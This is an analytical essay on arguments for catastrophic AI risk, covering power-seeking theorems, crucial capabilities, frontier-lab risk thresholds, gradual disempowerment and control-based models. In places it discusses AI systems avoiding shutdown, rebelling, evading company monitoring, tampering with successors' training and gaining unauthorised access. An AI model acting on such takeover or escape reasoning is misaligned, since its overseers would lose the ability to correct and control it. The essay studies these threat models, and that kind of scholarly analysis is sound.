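Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which they subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. They prove that situations with more options tend to give an agent more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. "Tend" means that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

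Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in one of two places. If we assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 at random to shutdown and the two places, the highest reward will be in the room two times out of three, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In the risk argument, avoiding shutdown mostly explains why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking power, so proponents still have to explain why the AI would seek it.

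He also shows that if agents behave as the counting suggests, developers could make them safe by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 1,000 states in the example above, the best outcome would be there about 99.8% of the time. But if a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, we can infer little from the number of options about what it will choose.

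Thorstad's last objection is that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, for example, and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers on paper, but that doesn't show he could easily have grown up to prefer robbery. Carlsmith accepts a version of this point in the 2024 essay and credits it to Ben Garfinkel. In that version, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to think a particular car won't run.

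In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea against an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He models our ignorance of an agent's goals as a random ranking of outcomes and concludes that power is useful for most goals. But he proves that options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. If one option lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another between C and D, we can't predict which option it will take without knowing what it wants.

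An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If an agent with power could bring about any of 99 outcomes, and an agent without it would get the one remaining outcome, then 99% of random rankings of those outcomes favour taking power. Tarsney therefore reaches much the same conclusion as Carlsmith by a different method, since the usefulness of power best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining that much power. But his result doesn't answer the objection about random goals. Developers know something about the goals they train into an AI, and Tarsney says it is unclear how hard it will be to remove dangerous tendencies.

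### When the planning happens outside the model

Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI might consist of many specialized services without any unified agent. One service could translate, another could design proteins, and none would have objectives beyond its task. If he is right, people could automate most of the work that calls for powerful AI without building systems that meet the planning condition, and premise 2 would be false.

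Carlsmith replies that services can combine to form an agent. To automate a chief executive's planning, a company might use one system to predict how a plan would affect long-term earnings and another to generate plans that score well. A third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide it into tasks. Together, these systems would be trying to maximize the company's earnings, even though none of them would be doing so alone. People could do some of the steps as a check, though he expects pressure to remove the people once they slow the process down.

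This reply shows that a collection of services can be an agent, but not that companies will have to assemble one. Carlsmith is cautious about that further claim, because claims that AI will need some human ability to do some human task have often been wrong. He would find it a substantial source of comfort if planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful. So far, developers seem to want agents. Tarsney describes how they embed a language model in a larger program. The program takes an objective from a user, has the model write a plan, carries it out and revises it in response to feedback. Such a program may well be an agentic planner, even though a model that only writes plans isn't.

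A person can supply the missing planning too. An intelligence agency might have an AI that is superhuman at cyberattacks but has no objectives of its own. The agency's officers could choose the targets, decide when to attack and when to hide, and respond to countermeasures. The computer worm Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no understanding of power and didn't need any, because its makers did the strategic thinking. An AI with advanced capability alone might therefore be enough for a catastrophe, and it might arrive years before any APS system.

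This is a good objection to treating the three conditions as necessary for AI catastrophe in general. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith's own argument, which concerns only power-seeking that the designers didn't intend. The officers and their AI arguably form an APS system together, but his 2025 essay doesn't count an agent as an AI agent if humans make up significant parts of it. The distinction also matters in practice, because officers have to communicate with each other and can go to prison or change their minds.

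An agency's officers can direct only so many operations at once. If the agency wanted to defeat every rival government, its officers' time and judgement would soon limit what the AI could do. The obvious remedy would be to let the AI do more of the planning. To plan well against governments, the AI would need an accurate picture of how they gain and keep power, and it would then meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions.

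## Single dangerous capabilities without general intelligence

An AI that excels at cyberattacks but has no objectives of its own can still be dangerous if an intelligence agency directs it. Some writers therefore base the capability premise on one skill or a short list of skills rather than on general intelligence. Sotala argues for this in detail in a 2018 book chapter, which he summarizes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*.

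### Crucial capabilities

According to Sotala, superintelligence worries people because we assume it has whatever cognitive abilities a takeover requires. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were too "dumb" in other ways to count as superintelligent, and that people who watched only for superintelligence might miss it. He calls such abilities crucial capabilities. He focuses on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, because an AI could use them to do major damage, and expects that there are others.

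The argument is nearly true by definition, since anything with all the abilities that a takeover requires could presumably carry one out. But it leaves open how many abilities are required. A fairly narrow AI could have the full set if hacking were enough, but if a takeover also required persuasion, military planning and the ability to recover from setbacks, an AI with the full set might be close to AGI. Sotala calls his imagined system an AGI, though he thinks crucial capabilities could also appear in much narrower systems.

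He wants to replace one detailed story with several possible routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so a disaster can't be more probable than the least likely of them. Carlsmith's six premises are an example. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so a disaster is at least as probable as the most likely of them. A critic who shows that an AI couldn't win by hacking therefore still has to address biology and manipulation.

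But each route has its own conditions. Suppose a biological attack requires an AI with the skill, someone who wants to use it, access to materials, and defences that fail. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the route has about a 6% chance of succeeding. With three such routes, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 18% if they were independent. Real routes aren't independent, and the total would probably be lower, because a society that guards its laboratories well probably guards its computers well too.

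### What level of skill is dangerous

We can assume that a superintelligence is good enough at everything that matters, but an argument based on a crucial capability has to specify how good the AI must be at it. Sotala thinks this depends on how serious a risk we mean and on the world's defences. An AI's skill at biological warfare, for example, might pose a major risk if countries are slow to detect outbreaks and a much smaller one if they are quick. In some situations very little skill is enough. He points out that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a third world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons.

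*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that policymakers judge new capabilities by whether they change the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, for example, or weaken biosecurity safeguards. A fixed threshold on a test can't settle this, because the defences may have changed since the threshold was set.

AI can also strengthen the defences. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, so an attacker who gets an equally skilled model next year won't be able to use those flaws against updated browsers. Defence is harder in biology. A software update can reach millions of computers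 within days, but people have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to one person at a time. The same level of superhuman skill could therefore be much more dangerous in biology than in hacking.

### Major and decisive advantages

Bostrom's takeover argument requires a decisive strategic advantage, one sufficient for complete world domination. Sotala thinks this requirement is too strong if we also care about catastrophes that fall short of a takeover. He introduces the major strategic advantage, which is sufficient "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", with ten million deaths as the threshold for "catastrophic". An AI that destroyed itself while killing most of humanity would have had a major strategic advantage without ever dominating the world.

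Sotala argues that an AI might rebel before it is likely to win, because waiting could lower its chances. Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of success today and a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 90% chance that a rival AI will take over before then and shut it out. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better by acting now, even though it will probably fail. An AI might also want something less than world domination, such as enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs.

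In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build misaligned systems that aren't very capable. The systems rebel despite poor odds because they expect a stronger AI to appear soon, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The five-step argument for misalignment doesn't need its fourth step here, in which the AIs prevail, because they can kill millions of people and still lose. They still need unintended aims, the ability to plan and a reason to act, so the scenario requires less capability than a takeover but almost as much agency.

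A major strategic advantage, like transformative AI, is defined by its effect, so anyone who uses the concept in a premise also has to name a crucial capability and the defences that capability would overcome.

### Misuse and takeover

People who say that AI doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous may be making either of two claims:

- A person could cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI with one dangerous skill.
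- An AI with one dangerous skill could take over by itself.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* concedes that loss of control depends on AGI, but argues that many other serious risks don't. An expert with bad intentions could use a model that is good at biology to develop a new bioweapon. Narrow systems could also carry out damaging cyberattacks at scale, or help people without expertise build a dirty bomb.

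The first claim is easier to defend because the AI only has to provide the knowledge that a terrorist lacks. The terrorist can do the rest, such as choosing the target, renting a laboratory, ordering equipment and hiding from the police.

At least two steps of the takeover argument fail if the AI has expert virology instead of general intelligence. An AI that knew only virology would have no plans and no understanding of power, so it would have no reason to seek power. Even if it released a plague, it would not gain control over anything. An AI that was superb at hacking could steal money and computers, and perhaps seize weapons, but it would still have to decide what to do with them. Social manipulation comes closest to being enough, because an AI could persuade people to lend it their other skills. But manipulating people in many different professions for months would take a great deal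 of general knowledge.

Transformer still concedes too much, because an APS system could threaten a loss of control without being AGI. A takeover therefore probably requires several abilities that work together, but not the full human range. Sotala's argument works well for takeover if we read "crucial capabilities" as such a combination, but if we read it as a single skill, the argument supports only the claim about misuse.

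The misuse claim also depends on how many people would want to cause such harm. Suppose one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could make one. If only 10,000 people have the expertise, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gives ten million people the same ability, the expected number is 10, even though people are no more malicious and the weapon is no deadlier.

This calculation assumes that a lack of knowledge is what stops people, which may be wrong. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. A knowledgeable AI would help their successors a great deal if these groups failed because they didn't know enough, but much less if they failed because of poor laboratory technique, quarrels or arrests.

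### Could one skill lead to an existential catastrophe?

Even a very deadly attack might leave enough people alive to rebuild. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Civilization survived both. In a footnote, Grey and Segerie accept that a collapse could be permanent but call this extremely unlikely.

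Unlike a power-seeking AI, a virus also can't plan around efforts to stop it. Survivors can isolate themselves, and the attackers may be dead or in prison. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues more broadly that people who warn of extinction from AI rarely explain, step by step, how today's systems would lead to it. This is a serious gap in an argument that relies on one narrow skill.

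The opposing argument relies mostly on what happens after a first catastrophe. Sotala thinks a catastrophe could cause "global turbulence", in which institutions come under strain and people find it harder to coordinate and plan for the long term. Another AI project might then go out of control and do even more damage because nobody could stop it. The first catastrophe would make an existential one more likely without being existential itself.

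The skill would also remain available after the first attack. A society that can recover from one engineered pandemic might not recover from a new one every few years, especially if each attack killed some of the people who knew how to respond. A government could instead use AI for surveillance and repression to stay in power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe even without mass killing.

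These indirect routes are more plausible than immediate extinction, but they all need something besides the original skill. Turbulence leads to permanent disaster only if a dangerous AI project, or something equally bad, arises while the world is weakened. Repeated attacks do so only if safeguards keep failing. A dictatorship would have to survive succession struggles and revolts to be permanent, and that might take much broader AI than surveillance software. A single skill could therefore contribute to an existential catastrophe, but the case that it would be enough on its own is weak.

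### From dangerous capabilities to company policy

Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, turned the concern about particular skills into a proposal for testing AI models. They wanted developers to test separately for dangerous capabilities and for a propensity to use them harmfully. They listed nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape, earn money and run more copies of itself).

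All three of Sotala's examples are on the list, if we count biological weapons under weapons acquisition. Shevlane and colleagues left out abilities that are useful for almost everything, such as understanding text. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and didn't think each item was dangerous by itself. They also noted that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability.

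Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A tester can then assess the capability premise without first estimating how likely either is. "Extreme" could mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption, so this threshold is well below ten million deaths.

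Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed such tests as a safety standard for regulators. Companies soon adopted versions of the idea voluntarily. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its first Preparedness Framework that December.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company chose these areas by asking whether each had a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that people couldn't already achieve with the tools of 2021, and whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

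A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

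The Critical level requires considerably more. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI warns that a lone actor could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

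OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it requires them during development as well, and its framework commits it to halting development until it has specified the safeguards.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a High rating for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity and announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

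On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In November, it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and gave it to a small group of vetted customers.

The Critical threshold marks the point at which OpenAI thinks a model would be too dangerous without much stronger safeguards. Astra's release shows that the company doesn't expect catastrophe to follow whenever a model reaches it. The months since the release are only weak evidence that such a capability is harmless, because most people can't use a version without the safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework,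 so the thresholds may also change soon.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use new or existing weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

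CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets this team design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best AI models were still those of 2023.

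CB-1 is mainly about how many people could carry out an attack, while CB-2 is mainly about how bad the worst attack could be. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its biological thresholds. The High level covers models that can help novices with known threats, while the Critical level covers models that can help experts with highly dangerous new threats, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat when connected to the right equipment.

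| Threshold | Company's assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber reached it |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Claude Mythos Preview likely crossed it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross it |

The assessment of Mythos Preview comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documents. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, reports that Anthropic relied mostly on tests run by people for Mythos 5.1, and that the model did not show enough strategic judgement or original expertise in those tests.

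Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older version focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. The new wording looks more demanding, since a model could greatly help such a team without replacing a world-leading specialist. Anyone comparing CB-2 assessments from before and after the change should check which definition applied.

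### What the thresholds leave out

Neither company uses AGI in any of these thresholds. OpenAI mentions it in the framework's opening sentence, as part of the company's mission, but defines its danger levels by what a model can do. This fits the view that AGI isn't necessary for catastrophe, but it isn't strong evidence, because OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure, and a skill may be easier to test for than general intelligence. The companies also disagree about which skills deserve a threshold, since Anthropic's policy has none for cyberattacks.

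The first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level was general-purpose, which suggests that dangerous skills may arrive together with broader ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit based on a more general measure, perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and he expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a level they won't pass until they can monitor AI behaviour better.

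Perplexity would be a poor measure of any single dangerous capability, as Pachocki partly acknowledges. It doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and a model that reasons at length before it answers can become more capable without any improvement in perplexity. A specialized biology model might also be dangerous while predicting ordinary text badly. But a limit on general capability could cover dangerous skills that nobody had thought to test for.

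For misaligned AI, both companies describe more than a single skill. OpenAI warns that a model with advanced cyber skills and the ability to act alone over long periods could evade the company's monitoring, which would weaken its control of every other risk. Anthropic's misalignment threshold requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous, goal-directed action and subterfuge, but it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's main near-term example is an AI working inside a major AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors or with evidence about their safety.

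## Views on which control over resources matters more than capability

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends partly on how much access people give an AI. Some writers go much further and argue that what AI is allowed to control matters more than how capable it is. One group expects people to hand over control gradually until they can't get it back, without any single AI system crossing a dangerous threshold. The other thinks people can keep control however capable AI becomes, so it doubts that capability leads to catastrophe.

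### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy that could. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because you have earned some too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.

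If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't treat all of them too badly, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state can keep the army and the elite loyal without taxing its citizens, so it has less need to listen to them. If AI also ran the police and the army, revolt would no longer be a realistic last resort.

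They extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its believers eventually has none left to spread it, which has limited how much harm such ideologies can do. AI systems that spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.

Firms and states adopt AI because their competitors do, so none of this requires an AI that seeks power. Making each system obey its user wouldn't solve the problem, since the user may be a company that wants to replace its staff.

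Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would make people depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose their say over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some necessities become unaffordable.

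### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, finds this account too mechanical because in it each change reinforces the next and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. The expectation of very advanced AI might cause an upheaval before the AI arrives. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Roland, who argues that military technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

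Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička is right that this outcome is far from certain, but his historical examples come from a world in which every government and army needed human workers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance would probably work best early, while a strike could still stop the economy. Unfortunately, people may also see the least reason to resist then, because they are getting richer.

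Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower anyone who can still overrule the system, replace it or change the rules. Someone who argues for an existential catastrophe also has to explain why all of these options would disappear.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

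Kasirzadeh is referring to familiar disruptions such as misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use of AI and economic instability. Researchers usually classify these as ethical problems, separate from existential risk. She thinks this is a mistake, because together they could become an existential risk.

Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment are both slow, but hers ends in a collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a world that might look prosperous throughout. Her disruptions also require much less capable AI. An AI can flood a country with convincing lies without being able to do anybody's job. Her accumulative hypothesis therefore has one of the weakest capability premises in the literature, but it relies on a strong assumption about how fragile society is. Societies have recovered from wars and plagues, so the argument needs a reason why a society weakened by AI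 would not.

The decisive hypothesis doesn't require AGI either. Kasirzadeh frames it in terms of AGI and superintelligence because influential writers do, but says the catastrophe would be just as decisive if a narrow system with one extremely dangerous ability caused it.

### Whether the premise is AGI under another name

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. This conclusion is about how AI progresses, not how capable it becomes, since many small improvements can add up to a very large one. Their economic argument supposes that machines will eventually do "virtually any cognitive task more efficiently" than people. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, but more demanding in one respect, because the machines must also be cheaper than people.

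These views need a strong concept of capability because weaker technology has so far left people with work to do. Calculators took over arithmetic, for example, but people still had to decide what to calculate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* rates the competency that gradual loss of control requires as "variable", but the pathway it describes would require very competent AI, because AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford to meet their basic needs.

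These abilities still differ from AGI because no single system has to be general. They can be spread across thousands of products, such as one that prepares tax returns and another that flies drones. None of these products has to plan, understand power or defeat anyone. The premise resembles Carlsmith's reading of "human-level" as a degree of automation across the whole economy.

Suppose AI replaces most office workers but no nurses, electricians or soldiers. Office workers would lose much of their bargaining power, but a government would still need the others, who could strike or refuse orders. This would not be enough to permanently disempower nearly everybody. That probably requires capable robots as well as cognitive AI, because otherwise people would still maintain the power stations.

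AI well short of AGI could do serious harm, including a lot of political damage. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rentier states became less answerable to their citizens without any AI, because they had a source of money other than taxing them. The existential version of the argument, though, seems to need AI systems that together come close to AGI, even if no single system does.

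### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to matter a great deal, but in the way electricity and the internet did. They think the effects of AI depend less on intelligence than on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, develops the distinction between capability and power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and belongs to the system itself, while power depends on the environment in which people place the system. The essay illustrates this with Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Some items on his list are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems. Others are things that people would have to let the AI do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. A laboratory could use an AI that excels at proving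 theorems without giving it any way to order materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone by contrasting it with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the bomb worked once it had exploded, and it affected the war almost immediately. They expect people to disagree about whether a system is AGI, and they expect its effects to take longer. People already disagreed in 2025 about whether OpenAI's o3 model qualified. A new model changes the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganized, which took decades with electricity and computing. Even during the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. They estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind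 American ones at the time.

This is a strong case against treating an announcement of AGI as the moment of danger, but some level of capability may still be dangerous. Useful applications spread slowly partly because hospitals and banks have to be careful. A criminal whose AI can break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to adopt AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is normal, since the effects may be gradual only at first. It also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

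Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep AI, such as self-driving cars, under adequate oversight because deploying it without oversight is bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce this where necessary. Kulveit and colleagues predict instead that firms with strict human oversight will lose out to firms that let AI decide. Both predictions could be right about different decisions. Everyone can see when a self-driving car crashes, and the manufacturer pays. But a company that lets AI choose its suppliers, and then its investments, may never have such an obvious failure to learn from, so the incentive for oversight is weakest in the cases that matter most for gradual disempowerment.

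The two camps may also disagree less about capability than they appear to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over many kinds of work, including most of the decisions that Tim Cook made at Apple, though the post's author worries about having misunderstood him. If the interpretation is correct, "normal" AI could do much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the camps disagree about whether people would keep their authority afterwards.

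Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one large exception, recursive self-improvement. They think bottlenecks will probably limit AI's ability to speed up AI research, but they say they could be wrong, and that there might then be some abrupt effects. They want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, and add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since either could arrive without the other.

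### Fast catastrophe as a conjunction

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the emphasis on control a formal treatment. He splits an AI's real-world competence into three ingredients:

- Intelligence (I) is how good the system is at picking hypotheses that pass an experimental test, given fixed knowledge and computing power.
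- Knowledge (K) is the relevant information it can reach without running experiments or expanding its permissions.
- Control (C) is the set of actions it can carry out with its present permissions, tools and access.

With each on a scale from 0 to 1, he writes

competence = IKC + KC + C.

A brilliant, well-informed AI with very little access (I = K = 1, C = 0.1) scores 0.3, while a dull, ignorant one with complete control (I = K = 0.1, C = 1) scores 1.11. Luuk compares the second to a leader of ordinary ability who inherits a dictatorship and does enormous harm.

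He presents the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. It can't be evidence that control matters most, because that conclusion is built into it. A small increase in C raises the total by that increase times IK + K + 1, which is at least 1, while the same increase in I is multiplied by only KC, which is at most 1.

His account of fast catastrophe has more to test. "Fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years.

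- T1: A superintelligent system exists.
- T2: It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a), or it doesn't (T2b).
- T3: If it doesn't, it gets the knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns the knowledge into catastrophic control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- T5: With enough knowledge and control, it is able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

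A fast catastrophe follows if

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a.

T5 is close to true by definition. It also doesn't mention intelligence, so a mediocre system with the same knowledge and control would be just as able to cause the catastrophe. Superintelligence matters in this chain because it could make T3a and T4a more likely, and the argument depends on how much more likely it makes them.

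Luuk doubts T3a wherever the system needs new knowledge of the physical world, because experiments take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012. He simulates agents that search for useful discoveries among many worthless ideas. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. A test takes the same amount of time for every agent, and in some runs ten of the possible discoveries also require a slow authorization.

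| Setting | Time for an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Time for a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorization delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The speedup can't exceed the ratio of the two β values, which is 9 here. Delays slow the superintelligent agent proportionally more, because it otherwise wastes so little time.

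The results follow from the assumptions, but the most important assumptions are hard to check. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and if it were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. Luuk also holds the length of a test fixed, though he acknowledges that better instruments could make later experiments much faster. Even on his figures, a superintelligence would do ten years of physical research in a little over a year, which would be extraordinary even though it counts as slow by his definition.

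T2a is also a problem. If published knowledge is already enough to cause a catastrophe, the experiments don't matter and the argument depends entirely on T4. Luuk accepts this.

Most importantly, his conditions are jointly sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary for a catastrophe in general. If T3a or T4a fails, that rules out one fast route. A catastrophe could still come from the AIs Karnofsky describes, which slowly earn money and rent servers, or from gradual disempowerment, in which people give AIs control themselves.

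### Control that nobody granted

Capability and power are different, but enough of the right capability can produce power. This is the most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between the two. A theorem prover in a sealed computer has only the power its owners give it, but an AI that is good at hacking or persuasion can use those capabilities to get more. It might steal a password or talk an employee into approving a payment. AI agents did reach systems without permission in 2026, as in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses.

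Luuk includes this possibility in T4 and answers it case by case. He concedes that escalation could be fast where everything that matters is digital and nothing requires separate approval. Elsewhere, he thinks good design can stop it. For example, deceiving one employee achieves little if a critical action needs several people, an independent identity check and a physical key.

Luuk's opponents can reply that every complex system has some flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, restricting control is ultimately futile and only the AI's own aims could protect us. But he denies that superintelligence alone makes it true. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and finish before the defenders reacted. Whether it could do all this depends on the system it was attacking.

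I think this is right, but less reassuring than it might seem. The defences he recommends take time and money, and he admits that commercial pressure works against them. Grace's point that intelligence rarely makes up for a lack of position also becomes weaker as firms give AI agents accounts, budgets and authority over code, because an agent that starts with these needs to steal much less.

### What each side would count as evidence

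Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount AI spends without supervision, and its role in courts, lawmaking and security forces. Increases in these measures would support their argument, but healthy wages today would be only weak evidence against it, since they expect wages to rise before they fall. A better test is whether governments keep serving people whose work they don't need. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can withstand some of the pressure to neglect citizens, although Norway still needs and taxes its workers.

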